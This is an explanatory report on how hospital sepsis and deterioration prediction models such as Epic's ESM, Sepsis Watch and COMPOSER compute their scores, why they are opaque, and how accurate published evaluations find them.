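Epic started with 900 candidate variables and kept 66 features, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). The features cover age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, drugs, procedures and the patient's earlier use of care.

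A toy model with three trees shows the arithmetic. The numbers are invented and already include the fraction ν.

| Step | Added to log-odds | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| Tree 1: lactate is high | +0.9 | −2.6 | 6.9% |
| Tree 2: breathing is fast | +0.7 | −1.9 | 13.0% |
| Tree 3: a doctor has ordered a blood culture | +0.4 | −1.5 | 18.2% |

The starting value is realistic, since 2.9% of the hospital visits that Dutta and colleagues studied involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. A nurse could read this table and see that lactate mattered most. The culture order's effect in percentage points is harder to state because it depends on when that step is added. It raised the risk by about 5 points as the last step, but would have raised it by only 1.4 points as the first, from 2.9% to 4.3%. The contributions add up in log-odds, and the same increase in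 log-odds changes the percentage by different amounts depending on the starting risk.

Real trees contain several questions in a row. The first tree might check whether lactate is above 2, then whether the patient is over 70, then whether the last blood pressure was below 100, and add 0.9 only if all three answers are yes. With other answers, the same lactate might add 0.2 or subtract something. If a model has 500 trees with up to six questions each, a patient's score is the sum of 500 numbers, each of which may depend on six features. Lactate might appear in 150 of the trees. A computer can print all 500 numbers, but none of them is "the points for lactate", and reading them all would take too long to be practical at the bedside.

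ImmunoScore also uses trees, in what is called a random forest. Each tree is built from a different random sample of patients and makes its own prediction. The software averages these predictions instead of adding up corrections, but the result is about as hard to interpret.

### Sepsis Watch: filling in the curves

A tree treats the latest pulse and the trend in pulse as separate features that someone had to define in advance. The developers of Sepsis Watch wanted a model that could use the whole course of the hospital stay, so they combined two methods.

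The first, a Gaussian process, estimates what each vital sign and blood test would have shown in the hours when nobody measured it. It produces a range of plausible curves that pass near the actual readings, and the range widens as the last reading gets older. In the basic version, the link between measurement m at time t and measurement m′ at time t′ is:

covariance = K(m, m′) × e^(−|t − t′| / l)

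K describes how closely two measurements move together, so a rising pulse can shift the blood pressure estimate when the last blood pressure reading is old. The number l sets how fast a reading loses its relevance. If l is 10 hours, the correlation between a reading and the true value of the same measurement falls to 0.37 after 10 hours and 0.14 after 20. Futoma and colleagues improved on this version by adding three such terms, so that the model could account for both fast-changing and slow-changing measurements. They also let each drug dose raise or lower the expected curves, with an effect that fades over time.

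The second method is a recurrent neural network, which processes the stay hour by hour. At each hour it combines the new inputs d with a set of stored numbers h that summarise the earlier hours:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, dₜ)

The network's inputs are the values estimated from the curves, background facts such as age and earlier illnesses, the drug counts, and the records of which tests staff took. It has two layers of 64 units each, and a final step converts their output to a risk between 0 and 1. The numbers stored in the network do not correspond to anything a clinician would recognise, such as "kidney function".

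*Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier* (2017), which describes the first version of the model, reports that the curve-fitting raised AUROC by 4.3% over the same kind of network without it. The advantage over simpler formulas is more modest. Bedoya and colleagues compared several methods on the same Duke patients and allowed each method three alarms an hour. Of about 18 sepsis cases a day, the Sepsis Watch model caught 10.5 early, a random forest 10.1, Cox regression 9.5, and a penalised logistic regression 8.0. Both regressions add up fixed coefficients, so a person could write out either formula on a page. The Sepsis Watch model, the least readable of the methods, caught one more case a day than Cox regression.

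### COMPOSER: when the software returns no score

All the formulas above except ImmunoScore's produce a number for almost any patient, including one unlike anyone in the training data. COMPOSER has an extra step that can return "indeterminate" instead. This step uses conformal prediction, which tests whether a new case resembles stored examples.

First, a small neural network compresses the weighted features into a shorter list of numbers, H. The developers keep two sets of these lists from past patients, one from hours that preceded sepsis and one from hours that did not. The software then measures how unusual each list is within a set. The unusualness η of list i is minus the sum of its similarities to all the others:

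ηᵢ = −Σⱼ (Hᵢ · Hⱼ) / (‖Hᵢ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖)

Each term in the sum is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so a list that resembles few others has a high η. The software calculates η for the new patient as well, and then finds the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual:

p-value = (number of stored examples with η at least as high as the new patient's) / (number of stored examples)

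Suppose each set holds 1,000 examples. If 30 of the septic examples and 20 of the others are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.02. Neither exceeds the cut-off of 0.05, so the software returns "indeterminate". If 120 of the septic examples were at least as unusual, the patient would resemble that set closely enough for the software to calculate a risk.

Shashikumar and colleagues tested the model on more than six million hourly predictions from two health systems. It returned "indeterminate" for roughly 20% of the hours without impending sepsis and 8% of the hours before sepsis. Typically, about 1% of patients who developed sepsis had no usable score at any point in the period beforehand. At the second health system, the model raised 78% to 85% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network. Some of that reduction may come from the weighting by age of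 result, which the ordinary network also lacked.

The developers chose the stored examples partly by how much data was missing and how well the model had predicted them, so a patient's record can count as unfamiliar, and the result as indeterminate, simply because staff have run few tests. An indeterminate result doesn't mean the patient is low-risk. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that how staff should respond to one is not obvious, and suggest that the software might recommend further laboratory tests.

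### Why a score of 30 may not mean 30%

All these formulas produce a number between 0 and 1, but it often isn't a true probability. COMPOSER's developers trained it on batches in which half of the hours preceded sepsis, compared with only 3% to 5% in the hospital data. They did this because a model can achieve a low average error on rare events by always predicting "no". If nothing else corrected for the change, an output of 0.5 would correspond to a true risk of about 4% where 4% of hours precede sepsis.

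Developers can rescale the output to match observed frequencies. Bhargava and colleagues did this for ImmunoScore by fitting a second formula that converts the forest's predictions into the share of patients who had sepsis. The software then sorts patients into four bands. A result in the highest band multiplies the odds of sepsis by 8.3, and a result in the lowest divides them by about 10. In a group where 22% of patients have sepsis, as in the study's outside hospitals, that works out to a risk of about 70% in the highest band and 3% in the lowest.

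ESM v2 produces a score from 0 to 100. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and Tuttle and colleagues also say the score is not an absolute probability. Epic shares the full details of how it developed the model only with its customers.

Even a well-calibrated score can become wrong when it moves to another hospital. Suppose a score of 30 really means 30% at a hospital where 7.1% of patients develop sepsis, the rate at Oregon Health & Science University in Wong and colleagues' study. At MetroHealth in Cleveland the rate was 2.2%. If septic and non-septic patients looked the same in both places, the odds would change in proportion to the base odds:

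new odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.022 / 0.978) / (0.071 / 0.929) = 0.126

Odds of 0.126 are a risk of about 11%, so the same number on the screen would mean roughly a third of the risk.

Epic tries to reduce such differences by letting hospitals tune ESM v2 on their own patients. It developed the original model with data from three health systems. At Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the type of model, the inputs and the training settings, and the hospital group then trained the model on about 250,000 of its own visits. A hospital can also use the original "global" version without tuning, as Tufts Medicine did in Tuttle and colleagues' study. Two hospitals that use ESM v2 may therefore have trees with different questions or different numbers at the ends.

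All four of the sites Wong and colleagues studied had tuned the model, but the same score could still mean different risks at different sites. In Oregon, 26% of patients who reached a score of 29 went on to have sepsis, compared with only 20% of patients who reached 35 at MetroHealth.

### Setting the threshold and recalculating

Each hospital therefore has to choose its own threshold. Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for evaluating ESM v2, and at Tufts the model caught 62% of sepsis cases at that threshold. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity at Mass General Brigham. At 9, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged about 19% of the patients without sepsis. For ESM v1, the studies pooled in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8.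 A hospital that kept its old threshold when switching from v1 to v2 could flag far more patients than it intended.

Some products don't display a numerical risk score. Bayesian Health's device shows only a flag that reads "Sepsis Risk High". Sepsis Watch sorts patients into coloured cards: red for high risk, orange for medium, yellow for low and black for patients who already meet the sepsis criteria.

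All of these systems except ImmunoScore repeat the whole process throughout the stay. ESM v2 does so every 15 minutes, and Sepsis Watch and COMPOSER do so every hour. At the University of Michigan, half of the patients received at least 93 ESM v2 scores, and a quarter received 299 or more. Each new score is another chance to cross the threshold, so longer stays produce more false alarms at the same threshold. A hospital can limit repeat alerts by silencing them for some hours after the first. COMPOSER's developers assumed a six-hour silence when they tested the model.

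Recalculation also lets a score respond quickly to new results. Futoma and colleagues describe a 37-year-old woman whose risk score rose after she entered intensive care following surgery for a clot in her lungs. It climbed to near certainty when a high lactate result arrived, 17 hours before her first antibiotics. They chose her case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the score gives that much warning.

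### Adding clinical notes

The features described so far leave out most of what doctors and nurses write. A doctor or nurse may note that a patient "looks unwell" or that a scan shows pneumonia, and that information might not appear anywhere else in the record.

One way to use notes is to turn them into numbers. For the intensive care model described in the previous section, Sadanandan took the latest radiology report and ran it through ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes, to get a list of 768 numbers. A second network shortened the list and blended it with a summary of the vital signs and blood tests:

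combined = g × measurements + (1 − g) × text

The weight g, which varies from patient to patient, sets how much each source counts. Adding the reports raised the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.786. Used alone, the reports predicted little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.527, partly because a third of the stays had no report and partly because the text stayed the same as the patient's condition changed from hour to hour. Nurses' and doctors' progress notes might add more, but the model did not include them.

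COMPOSER-LLM uses a language model more like a chart reviewer. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, left COMPOSER itself in place and sent only its uncertain cases to the language model:

1. If COMPOSER's score is above 0.75, the software issues an alert straight away. If it is below 0.5, nothing happens.
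2. If the score is in between, the software searches the patient's notes for the passages most relevant to each of about 50 signs, such as fever, confusion or a suspected bacterial infection.
3. The language model answers whether each sign is present. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
4. A separate formula uses the answers to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
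5. The software issues an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

The ranking in step 4 uses Bayes' rule. For a disease D and signs S₁ to Sₙ:

P(D | signs) ∝ P(D) × P(S₁ | D) × P(S₂ | D) × … × P(Sₙ | D)

This part is readable because each sign multiplies the probability by a known amount. But the formula treats the signs as independent once the disease is known, even though signs such as low blood pressure and low urine output often occur together.

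In emergency patients from late 2023, adding the language model raised the PPV from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.1%. A test on new patients in 2024, in which the software ran without alerting anyone, gave similar results. However, the counting method favoured the new system. For patients with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis ranked in the top five, but for patients without it, an alert counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient who didn't have it, the alert would have interrupted a nurse without lowering the PPV.

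A simpler version of the system gives a more cautious estimate because it calculated only the likelihood of sepsis and did not rank other diseases, so the uneven rule could not affect it. Its PPV was 31.9%, still about nine points higher than that of COMPOSER alone. Asking the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis worked badly, with a sensitivity of 34.4%. The team used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023 that is much weaker than current ones, so a newer model might do better on both tasks.

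Developers can also pretrain a model on whole records. They first train a network to predict missing or later entries from the rest of the record, which requires no sepsis labels, and then adjust it with a smaller set of labelled stays. This could in principle help with rare events, which have few labelled cases, and developers don't have to choose features by hand. Any gain has to be measured against simpler models on the same patients, and it may be small. In Sadanandan's comparison, without the radiology reports, a neural network that processed 48 hours of measurements in sequence reached an AUROC of 0.760, against 0.749 for boosted trees and 0.717 for logistic regression.

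## What makes a clinical score a black box

ESM v1 and Sepsis Watch are both black boxes to the doctor who gets the alert, but for different reasons. ESM v1 is a simple weighted sum whose coefficients Epic does not publish. Duke's developers published the method behind Sepsis Watch, but nobody could follow its calculations from a patient's chart to a score. The term "black box" can refer to at least four obstacles, each with its own remedy.

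| Obstacle | Who lacks the reasons | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: the developer does not publish the formula | Patients, independent researchers, most clinicians and, in part, the hospital | Publication, or access under a confidentiality agreement |
| Complexity: the formula is available, but nobody can follow it | Everyone, including the developer | A simpler formula |
| Missing rationale: anyone can do the sum, but nobody knows the medical reason for a weight | Everyone, including the developer | Medical research |
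| Missing display: the software holds the reasons, but the screen leaves them out | The clinician at the bedside, and the patient who asks | A better screen, and training in how to use it |

A complex formula is hard to follow even when it is published. If Epic published the decision trees of ESM v2, researchers could run the model and look for faults, but a nurse still could not use the trees at the bedside. Epic's own engineers could not keep all the trees in mind either, though they can experiment by, for instance, changing a patient's lactate and recalculating the score.

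When nobody knows why a variable predicts sepsis, disclosing more about the model won't explain it. Suppose a regression subtracts 0.3 from the log-odds of sepsis for patients with a history of high blood pressure. Anyone can do the subtraction, but the formula doesn't show whether those patients' usual drugs protect them or their doctors simply watch them more closely. The developer doesn't know either, and someone would have to study the patients to find out.

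Showing clinicians the reasons for a score may not be enough to make them understand it. CONCERN, a deterioration model based on nurses' record-keeping, shows each patient as a green, yellow or red circle. One click opens a dashboard showing the five kinds of input behind the colour, the weight of each and entries from the patient's record. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians at two hospitals who had used the model for one to six months. Some still understood it poorly, and a few complained that nobody had trained them. The hospitals had introduced it during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little chance to teach staff in person.

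The clinicians also had two kinds of question. Some wanted to know how the model works in general, such as how many past notes it uses, which could be explained in a leaflet. Others wanted to know why a particular patient was marked red, and many of them expected a single reading to be responsible, though there may be no such reading when a model combines many inputs.

### A simple formula behind a licence

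For an outsider, the main obstacle with ESM v1 is secrecy. Because the formula is so simple, the secret is also hard to protect from a determined customer. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, describe the score as a whole number from 0 to 100 that represents the estimated probability of sepsis. If two patients differ only in one yes-or-no input and score 5 and 8, the coefficient for that input is the difference between their log-odds:

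ln(0.08 / 0.92) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.44 − (−2.94) = 0.50

Because of rounding, the true coefficient could be between about 0.33 and 0.68, but comparing more pairs of patients would narrow the range. A hospital that knew exactly how Epic defined each input could in principle recover much of the formula this way, if its licence allowed it. The method would not work on ESM v2, which uses decision trees, because the effect of each input in a tree depends on the others.

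### Why Duke put interpretability second

Staff at Duke's hospital built Sepsis Watch from local records, so the model was a black box to them because it was complex, not because it was secret. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who were part of the team, give their reasons for making no deliberate effort to explain the model's output. US rules promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause. Experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis, and nobody fully understands how it develops, so it was unclear what a good explanation would look like. They also point out that doctors already rely on blood tests without knowing how the laboratory produces the result. Doctors know a test's sensitivity and specificity, and regulators check that it is reliable.

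The team focused on showing that the model worked at Duke. It compared the model with other methods on local patients and asked clinicians to review charts before it set the alert threshold. The software ran silently for three months, and only four clinical experts had access to it. The team also registered a trial in advance and set up an outside board to monitor safety. It wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet for front-line staff that borrows ideas from drug labels. The sheet lists the model's purpose, its accuracy and situations in which staff should not rely on it, such as intensive care. It also states that the model gives no rationale for a high score.

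Emergency physicians did not see the Sepsis Watch screen. Instead, a rapid response nurse phoned them with a patient's risk category. The physicians still wanted reasons, so the nurses began opening the patient's chart before they called in order to answer questions. The design team had not planned this step. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation even though a model's output does not, and that getting from the output to the decision takes considerable work.

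A nurse can find evidence for or against sepsis in the chart, but it may differ from the factors behind the model's score. She might cite a high lactate when the score rose mainly because of something else. The doctor would then have a sound reason to examine the patient but would have learned nothing about the model.

Duke's approach also depends on having the developers nearby. They kept a monitor in their office showing the live scores, and stayed responsible for repairs. Duke licensed the model to the company Cohere Med in July 2019. Another hospital that installs it can't rely on Duke's local tests, and the Model Facts sheet advises new users to run their own first.

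### Visible points and a nurse's worry

The NEWS chart fits on a page, and any nurse can add up the score. A patient who takes 20 breaths a minute scores 0 for breathing and one who takes 21 scores 2, though nothing in the body changes that abruptly between the two rates. Doctors can explain why fast breathing is a bad sign, but they can't show from physiology that 21 breaths a minute should count exactly as much as a systolic blood pressure of 95. The weights are a convention that lets staff calculate scores quickly and compare patients on one scale.

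An experienced nurse's worry has no published weights. One nurse told Schwartz and colleagues that nurses often "just kind of know" when a patient is not doing well, especially if they have cared for the same person for several days. Under the NEWS guidance, staff should act on such a worry whatever the total score. Hospitals that use NEWS, the most transparent of these scores, therefore also rely on a judgement that nobody can fully explain. But a doctor can question the nurse, who can go back to the patient and reconsider. Colleagues also learn over the years how often a nurse's worries prove right.

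CONCERN's developers tried to capture this worry indirectly. Nurses who are concerned about a patient tend to take vital signs more often and to write more notes or different ones, and the model looks for these changes. One nurse wrote a note at the end of every shift whatever had happened, and so doubted that the frequency of notes meant much.

### Opacity, inaccuracy, uncertainty and bias

Whether a model can be inspected does not determine whether it is accurate or fair. Bennett and colleagues studied five Colorado hospitals that had been screening for sepsis with a version of the early warning score, which nurses could check point by point. Over 8,206 hospital stays, this score predicted sepsis weakly, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.73 for Epic's ESM v1. The comparison may have favoured Epic's model, because the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic had when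 training it.

ESM v2 is secret and complex, but Wong and colleagues could still compare its performance across patient groups because they needed only the scores, the outcomes and the patients' characteristics. After accounting for how common sepsis was in each group, they found no sign that it worked much better or worse for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found similar results by race and sex, but the AUROC was 0.75 for patients over 69, compared with 0.86 overall. Outside auditors can find such a gap, but they can't easily trace its cause without the formula.

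Bias can also enter a score whose rules everyone can read. Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen saturation in patients with dark skin. If the oximeters on a ward read three percentage points too high in these patients, a true saturation of 93% would appear as 96%, and the patient would get 0 NEWS points instead of 2. The nurse would add the points correctly, but these patients would have to be sicker than others before anyone came to help.

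Uncertainty is also different from opacity. Even a visible, well-calibrated formula can't show which of the patients with a 20% risk will develop sepsis. A new blood test might help, but a clearer formula would not. An opaque model can still indicate when a prediction is uncertain, as COMPOSER does when it returns "indeterminate".

### What Epic tells its customers

In June 2021, a week after Michigan researchers publicised an unfavourable test of ESM v1, two clinicians who work for Epic defended its models in a company post, *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021). They wrote that clinicians can hover over the sepsis score to see which inputs it uses, and that customers can read the details of how Epic developed the model. Epic also gives hospitals a tool for testing the model on their own patients. The post does not mention whether customers can see the coefficients.

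Epic's customers know far more about its models than outside researchers do. Epic gives the details in documents called model briefs, and Dutta and colleagues cite the one for ESM v2, which is on Epic's website for customers. Staff at Mass General Brigham must also have known the model's inputs, because they had to match them to fields in their own records.

Even when a vendor documents a model, the documents can leave out much of what reporting guidelines ask for. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) compared one vendor's documents for 12 models in use with a list of 220 items drawn from 15 reporting guidelines. For the median model, the documents covered 39% of the items. They usually included the items that most guidelines ask for, but the documents for at least half the models could have given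 more information on fairness and on reliability, including tests at outside hospitals.

The published studies do not quote the licences, so it is less clear what customers may disclose. Customers have been able to publish test results, including bad ones. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers 22 outside evaluations of Epic's predictive tools at 34 sites. The articles on ESM v2 describe its features in broad groups but do not include its decision trees or state whether a contract prevented publishing them.

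### How the facts about Epic's models became public

Outsiders have learned about the two sepsis models piece by piece. Bennett and colleagues, whose hospitals licensed the first version in 2017, wrote a two-page article with an Epic employee as a co-author. They disclosed that the model was a penalised logistic regression, that Epic had built it with data from three health systems, and that its inputs included drugs and procedures as well as vital signs and laboratory results.

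University of Michigan researchers could test the model without its formula. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation on 77,000 adult inpatients. The software had already scored these patients during routine care, so the researchers only had to retrieve the scores and compare them with the diagnoses. Malcom reports that after the university's 2021 test, Karandeep Singh called for more regulatory oversight and for open-source models that outsiders could easily check.

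Journalists learned about the rebuilt model from company documents. These showed that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data and was changing its definition of sepsis onset, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. In an email quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, an Epic spokesperson then confirmed the new definition and said that development had begun in February 2021. For a separate investigation, STAT's Casey Ross interviewed employees of several health systems that used Epic's algorithms. According to Duke AI Health's summary of that article, researchers complained that the algorithms' opacity made them hard to evaluate and improve.

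Accounts differ even on basic facts. Wong and colleagues date the release of ESM v1 to 2018, although the Colorado hospitals were already running it in June 2017. Epic's spokesperson said that customers received ESM v2 in August, while Dutta and colleagues give November 2022. Epic's own accuracy figures for ESM v2 also vary. Wong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 across three health systems, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025. Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 to 0.88, also across three health systems. The two ranges may come from different analyses, but readers can't check this without access to Epic's documents.

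## How accurate the deployed models are

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

Tuttle and colleagues compared the scores from ESM v2 with patients' outcomes at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area, where the software was running without alerting anyone. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%. For 1,000 stays, that means:

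| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Only 20 of the 140 flagged patients have sepsis, which is a PPV of about 14.5%, or six false alarms for every true one. The model wrongly flags only about one in eight patients without sepsis, but they outnumber patients with sepsis 29 to 1. Specificity would have to rise to about 98% for half of the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity.

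Of the 860 patients who were not flagged, 98.5% did not have sepsis, compared with 96.7% of all the patients. A patient whose score stays below the threshold therefore has a risk of 1.5% instead of 3.3%, and more than a third of the patients with sepsis were not flagged.

Whether six false alarms per case are too many depends on what staff do after an alert. If a nurse spends two minutes at the bedside on each alert, finding one case takes about 14 minutes of nursing time. If a doctor starts antibiotics after every alert, six patients receive drugs they don't need.

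### The first Epic model

Epic's documentation for ESM v1 gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Ötleş and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and got 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that in their test, at a threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the flagged patients had it. Its specificity was 83%, so it flagged about 18% of all patients.

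Epic defended its models, and part of the dispute was over definitions. Epic counted stays billed as sepsis and dated onset to the clinician's intervention. Wong and colleagues, who tested both versions in 2026, name the outcome labels as one possible reason for the gap. They also suggest that the model relied on antibiotic orders as an input and did not transfer well to new hospitals. Definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the Colorado hospitals that also used billing codes got 0.73, still below Epic's range.

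The measured accuracy of ESM v1 depends heavily on whether late alerts count. A later study, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, where the model was alerting staff throughout 2023. Over the whole stay, the model flagged 41.5% of the patients with sepsis, and 31.4% of flagged patients had it, which looks much better than the Michigan result. But in half of the correctly flagged patients, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero.

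When Ostermayer and colleagues counted only alerts in the six hours before onset, the PPV fell to 7.6% and the sensitivity to 14.7%. Both figures are uncertain because they are based on 550 timely alerts, while the same article elsewhere reports 1,126.

### The rebuilt model at four health systems

The largest test of ESM v2, a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, covered 227,091 stays at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis patients before onset, then compared the trade-offs.

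| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| High scores per correct one, 4-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| High scores per correct one, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| High scores per correct one, rest of the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
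| Sepsis cases with no usable early score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The three "high scores" rows show how many scores exceeded the threshold for each one that was followed by sepsis within the stated period. At Michigan, only one high score in 69 was followed by sepsis within four hours. These rows count scores, not interruptions. The software recalculates every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for three hours adds 12 high scores.

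Wong and colleagues also simulated a rule that silences further alerts for eight hours after the first. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Alerts were most frequent just after admission, when staff are already examining the patient and ordering tests.

The last row makes the 60% sensitivity less impressive, because that figure leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria before they had a usable score. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Many of them were probably visibly ill on arrival, so an alert might have added little, but they still can't be counted as cases the model detected.

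ESM v2 still outperformed ESM v1 at every threshold and every site. On the same patients, ESM v1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. ESM v2's AUROC fell only slightly when Wong and colleagues moved the prediction deadline earlier, to the clinicians' first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. All four health systems had tuned ESM v2 on their own patients, so the results do not separate the effect of the new formula from that of the tuning.

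### Judging whole stays or single scores

An AUROC per stay is a narrower measure than it seems. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC of 0.86 across 31,951 stays, using one score from each. That score was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for patients without it.

Nobody on a ward could make that selection, because it requires knowing when the sepsis will begin. In an invented example, a patient spends four days in hospital before developing sepsis. Her score passes the threshold on Monday and Tuesday because of a reaction to surgery, then reaches 30 on Thursday, two hours before onset. The per-stay method records one correct alert. It leaves out the false alarms that a nurse answered on Monday and Tuesday, because they fall outside the eight-hour window.

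Length of stay also affects how accurate a model appears, because a patient who goes home from the emergency department after a few hours has had few chances to cause a false alarm. At Tufts, half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, while the median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days.

Tuttle and colleagues then judged the same model on its individual predictions. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the results. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one.

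In a further test, they silenced the software for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff repeated alarms. The AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms blocked later, correct alerts. For example, our invented patient's score could pass the threshold at midnight for some reason other than the infection, and the software would then send no alerts until eight in the morning, while the infection developed.

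Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour horizon, but got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85, higher than those at Tufts. Two differences may explain much of the gap. Tufts used Epic's general version of the model without tuning it, and Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour since admission before averaging. A model gets a higher AUROC from a single calculation across all hours if it gives higher scores to new arrivals, because most sepsis begins soon after admission. At Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours. Hourly AUROCs remove this advantage because they compare only patients who have been in hospital for the same time.

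The hourly method had few cases to work with after the first 12 hours, when only about 290 remained, spread over three days, or roughly four new cases an hour. The average weighted each hour based on its number of observations, so hours with many patients but few cases could pull the result up or down. If the figure for silenced alerts counts a silenced hour as an hour without a warning, a patient whom the software flagged five hours before onset looks like a missed case for most of those five hours, although the staff had been told.

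Tuttle and colleagues recommend reporting results both per stay and per prediction, though they acknowledge that results per prediction depend on the chosen windows and are harder to interpret. Results per stay are reasonable for a hospital that uses the score to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, but results per prediction are closer to what happens on the ward when an alert interrupts a nurse. Neither has an agreed horizon or silencing rule, so two hospitals could report both and still publish figures that aren't comparable.

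### Who is in the comparison

The choice of patients can change the AUROC as much as the choice of method. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained ESM v2 on 198,494 visits to the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024, without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUROC per stay was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. But 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only about 0.3% of those had sepsis. Including such visits can raise the AUROC, because a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia and low blood pressure.

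Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the model's AUROC was 0.75. The AUROC also varied with the triage category that nurses assign on arrival. It was 0.74 for the most urgent patients and 0.95 for the less urgent. The model is weakest at telling which of the patients who already look ill have sepsis, which doctors also find hard.

Location has a similar effect. For sepsis within eight hours, the software's scores had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. This may help explain the four-system results, in which ESM v2 did best at Emory and MetroHealth. Half of the stays there lasted about five hours or less, so many of the patients were probably easy to rank.

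Dutta and colleagues also applied three definitions of sepsis to the same scores: Sepsis-3, the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, and a computerised version of SEP-1, the definition used in the US government's measure of hospital quality. They compared the definitions using the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which is roughly the average PPV as the threshold falls and the model catches more cases. A random score would have an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the event.

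| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis under Sepsis-3. SEP-1 requires signs of inflammation as well as organ dysfunction, which may make its cases easier to distinguish, but fewer than half as many patients meet it. A vendor or a critic could therefore truthfully quote either 0.94 or 0.85 for the same software in the same hospitals, depending on the definition of sepsis. At a threshold of 9, which best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, the positive predictive value was 11.4%, so staff would have to assess nearly nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

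### Six deterioration scores compared

Scores for general deterioration are easier to compare, because researchers have run several of them on the same patients. Edelson and colleagues tested how well six scores predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, using the 362,926 Yale stays described earlier. To stop long stays from dominating the AUROC, they drew one random observation from each stay and repeated the draw 100 times.

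They also needed comparable thresholds because the scores use different scales, so they took NEWS as the reference. For the moderate-risk comparison, they set each score's threshold to catch about the same share of events as a NEWS of 5. For the high-risk comparison, they matched the specificity of a NEWS of 7.

| Score | AUROC | PPV, moderate risk | PPV, high risk | Median lead time, high risk |
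|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
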